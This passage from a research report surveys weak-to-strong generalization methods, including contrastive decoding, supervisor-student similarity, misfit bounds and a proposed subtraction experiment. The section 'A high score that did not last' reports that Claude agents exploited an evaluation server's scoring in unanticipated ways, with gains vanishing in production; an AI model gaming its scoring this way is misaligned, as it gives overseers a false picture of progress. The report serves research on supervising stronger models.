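*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) brings contrastive decoding into this setting, but uses it to improve the supervisor's text. The method, called ConG, has four steps:

1. Train a copy of a small chat model by direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers.
2. Answer each prompt by contrastive decoding, with the trained copy as the strong predictor and the original small model as the weak one.
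3. Fine-tune a large model on those answers.
4. Have the large model answer the same prompts, then train it to prefer the contrasted answers to its own.

Step 2 favours whatever the small model learned from preference training, because the log-ratio of its two versions acts as a reward. In the paper, α sets the amount of contrast, with α = 1 giving ordinary decoding and smaller values giving more contrast. This report's β equals (1 − α)/α. The main experiments used α = 0.5 for Qwen (β = 1) and α = 0.4 for Llama (β = 1.5). Most of the methods above work poorly with this much contrast.

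The small models had 3 billion parameters. The table shows how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the large model's answers to a reference model's, averaged over four scores from two benchmarks.

| What the large model learned from | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 35.2% | 26.5% |
| Text from the original small model | 23.4% | 14.1% |
| Weak labels with the confidence loss | 25.3% | 16.0% |
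| Text from the preference-trained small model | 35.9% | 27.2% |
| Contrasted text (steps 1 to 3) | 48.0% | 36.7% |
| Contrasted text, then preference pairs (all steps) | 52.7% | 41.6% |

The fourth and fifth rows are the cleanest comparison because both use the same preference-trained small model. Contrast added 12.1 points for Qwen and 9.5 for Llama. The methods ranked in the same order when GPT-5 judged the answers and when people rated a tenth of them. ConG also worked when the small and large models came from different families.

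The comparison with the confidence loss is less fair. Burns and colleagues designed that loss for questions with two possible answers, where it is easy to balance the student's answers, and they warned that this isn't practical for tasks with many possible outputs. The scores with this loss are also very close to those in the second row, so the student probably learned from the original small model's text, without the benefit of preference training.

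Both predictors that ConG contrasts in step 2 are small, and the large model is only trained on the result, so the experiment doesn't test whether subtracting a supervisor's predictions from its student's would help. The supervision also wasn't purely weak, because an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters chose the better and worse answers for step 1.

The main benchmarks also measure which answers a judge prefers, so they can't show whether the student gave correct answers that its supervisor lacked. On tests with right answers, the large Qwen model's scores fell only slightly with ConG, from 71.8% to 71.4% on MMLU and from 80.4% to 80.2% on GSM8K. Plain weak text lowered these scores to 67.6% and 75.3%. Contrast apparently kept the weak text from damaging what the student knew, while adding almost nothing to its correct answers.

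### Why weak labels need different models and subtraction needs similar ones

Goel and colleagues asked whether one can predict how much a student will gain. They measured how similar it was to its supervisor before training, using

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would pick the same answer if each sampled from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. If each is right on 80% of two-way questions, that is 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If two real models with that accuracy agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

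Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Much of this is unsurprising, because a student that does badly on a task before training is unlike its supervisor and also has more to gain. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between the two models, the correlation was −0.35, which is still unlikely to be chance.

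Goel and colleagues then split the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model got them right. The students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that only the ceiling model got right. This part of the gain must be elicitation, since the supervisor didn't have the answers. The students also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor got right. The usual ceiling is therefore not an upper limit, because the students learned things from the supervisor that training on correct labels had not brought out.

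This seems to contradict the error model from Tao and colleagues, in which subtraction works only if the two models share their errors. Both can hold because the weak model's prediction enters with opposite signs. The simplest picture of learning from weak labels is a mix of the two predictions, with a weight b on the weak one:

mix = strong + b(weak − strong)

Contrastive decoding is the same formula with b = −β. In the notation of the earlier error derivation, where the weak model's errors are k times as large and have a correlation of ρ with the strong model's, the variance of the mix as a multiple of the strong model's own is

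(1 − b)² + b²k² + 2b(1 − b)kρ

The last term is positive for a mix, so the models' shared errors add up, but negative for subtraction, so those errors cancel. The table shows the result for k = 1.5.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Equal mix (b = 0.5) | Subtraction (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 2.81 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.69 |
| 0.7 | 1.34 | 1.24 |
| 0.9 | 1.49 | 0.79 |

With a very small weight, mixing helps and subtraction hurts if ρ is below 1/k, and the reverse is true if ρ is above it. Only someone with correct answers can measure k and ρ and tell which case applies to a given pair.

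Real training is more selective than a fixed mix, because a student can learn a supervisor's correct labels without learning its errors. However, Goel and colleagues found that among 130 existing models, the mistakes of more capable models overlapped more, even between models from different developers. This trend is bad for weak supervision, but it should favour subtraction, provided the weak model still makes the shared mistakes much more strongly than the strong one does.

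### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

Similarity before training is only a rough guide. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a tighter result about the student after training. They consider tasks where the answer is a number and the error is the average squared difference. The *misfit* is the error that remains between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels. Then

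student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The student's true error is lower than the supervisor's by at least as much as the student still differs from the supervisor's labels. If the supervisor's error is 10 and the difference is 4, the student's true error is at most 6.

The proof is geometric and assumes that training adjusts only the student's last layer, and that some setting of that layer would give the true answers. Training finds the setting whose answers are closest to the supervisor's labels. The lines from the student's answers to the labels and to the truth must meet at a right angle or wider, because otherwise a small step towards the truth would also bring the student closer to the labels. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from the student's answers to the labels and to the truth.

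Charikar and colleagues found that the gain closely matched the misfit, both on synthetic data and when predicting properties of molecules. They also suggest choosing, among students with different supervisors, the one whose supervisor's error minus misfit is smallest. On one set of molecules, this rule picked the best of eight students. But real students don't meet the theorem's conditions exactly, and all eight had true errors above the limits given by the formula. The chosen student's error was 1.07, and its limit was 0.90.

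The rule needs the supervisor's true error, which can't be measured without correct answers. Without that information, disagreement between the student and the supervisor doesn't show which is right. When Charikar and colleagues had the better network supervise the worse one, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student had lost. The theorem doesn't cover classification, which most of the experiments with language models involve.

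### Choosing among supervisors

When several weak supervisors are available, the most accurate one isn't always the best teacher. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) splits each supervisor's error into a part that the student can reproduce, which it inherits, and a part that it can't, which it filters out. A supervisor with large errors that the student can't reproduce may therefore be a better teacher than one with small errors that the student copies in full. In one of the paper's examples, two sets of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student ends up with an error of 3 with one set and 6 with the other.

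Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can settle the choice. They construct two possible sets of true answers, both consistent with the same predictions from every supervisor and student. Training on a certain supervisor's labels reduces the squared error by 3 under one set and increases it by 1 under the other. In one of the two cases, any rule that uses no correct answers will be wrong at least half the time about whether training helps.

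A few correct answers can help a lot, though, because the extra error from choosing badly shrinks in proportion to their number. The number required depends on how many supervisors there are, not on the size of the student. This is encouraging for a person who can verify only a few hard answers. However, the theory assumes squared error and a student whose predictions depend linearly on its training labels, and all the experiments use synthetic data.

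### A high score that did not last

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, also from 2026, shows how much of the gap can be recovered when correct answers are available for scoring. A Qwen chat model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised a base model with 4 billion. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four of the most promising published methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat dataset. A team of Claude agents then worked on the problem for five more days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97%.

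The agents could submit their work to an evaluation server, so they had feedback that a real weak supervisor wouldn't have. Anthropic says the agents also exploited the scoring in ways nobody anticipated. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains vanished in production. A method can evidently close nearly the whole gap on one benchmark without being a general way to supervise stronger models.

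### The missing test

No one seems to have published a test that subtracts a weak supervisor's scores from those of the student it trained and checks the difference against correct answers. Some of the results of such a test can be worked out in advance.

On a two-way question, let S be the student's log-odds for "yes" and W the supervisor's. Contrast gives

(1 + β)S − βW

When the two models give different answers, S and W have opposite signs, and subtraction only makes the student more confident in its answer. Subtraction changes the student's answer only when the supervisor gives the same answer much more confidently (at β = 0.5, W must be more than three times S). So it can only correct errors that both models make or spoil answers that both get right.

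In Goel and colleagues' figures, the supervisor and the ceiling model were both right on about 76% of questions and both wrong on about 11%. For a pair like that, subtraction would improve accuracy on these questions only if it reversed shared errors at more than seven times the rate at which it reversed shared right answers.

That could happen if students copy a label less confidently when they have knowledge that contradicts it. Suppose a supervisor wrongly gives "yes" a probability of 95%, and its student, which has some contrary knowledge, gives 60%. At β = 0.5, the student's "yes" falls to 30%, which changes its answer to the correct "no". But a student that is merely unsure of a correct "yes" would give the same 60%, and the same adjustment would make its answer wrong. If a student has copied its supervisor's probabilities exactly, S equals W and the student's probabilities stay the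 same at every value of β.

The geometric theory gives less reason to expect subtraction to help. In its simplest form, the student copies one part of the supervisor's error fully and the rest not at all. Subtraction then leaves the copied part unchanged, because both models share it equally, and adds β times the part that training had filtered out. With a supervisor's error of 10 and a misfit of 4, the student's error of 6 would rise to 7 at β = 0.5 and to 10 at β = 1, which erases the benefit of training. Subtraction could help only if real students copy errors partially, which this version of the theory rules out.

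An experiment to settle the matter could reuse the original set-up:

1. Train a supervisor, a student and a ceiling model as before, plus a second student with the confidence loss.
2. Fix β in advance, or choose it on easy questions where the supervisor is reliable.
3. Subtract the supervisor's scores from each student's on hard questions, and compare the results with correct answers that nobody has used until then.
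4. Repeat with a negative β, with a constant added to every score, and with a different weak model of the same accuracy in the supervisor's place.
5. Report separately on the questions both models got right, those both got wrong, and those where the student was confidently wrong.

Using a different weak model for comparison in step 4 would show whether a student's errors come from its supervisor. If they do, subtracting the supervisor's outputs should work better than subtracting the other weak model's. The test should also include questions with more than two possible answers, where subtraction can change the student's choice even when the models disagree.

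Human supervisors give verdicts rather than logits, so a small model trained to predict their verdicts would have to supply the logits. Subtraction could then remove only the human errors that this model had learned to reproduce.
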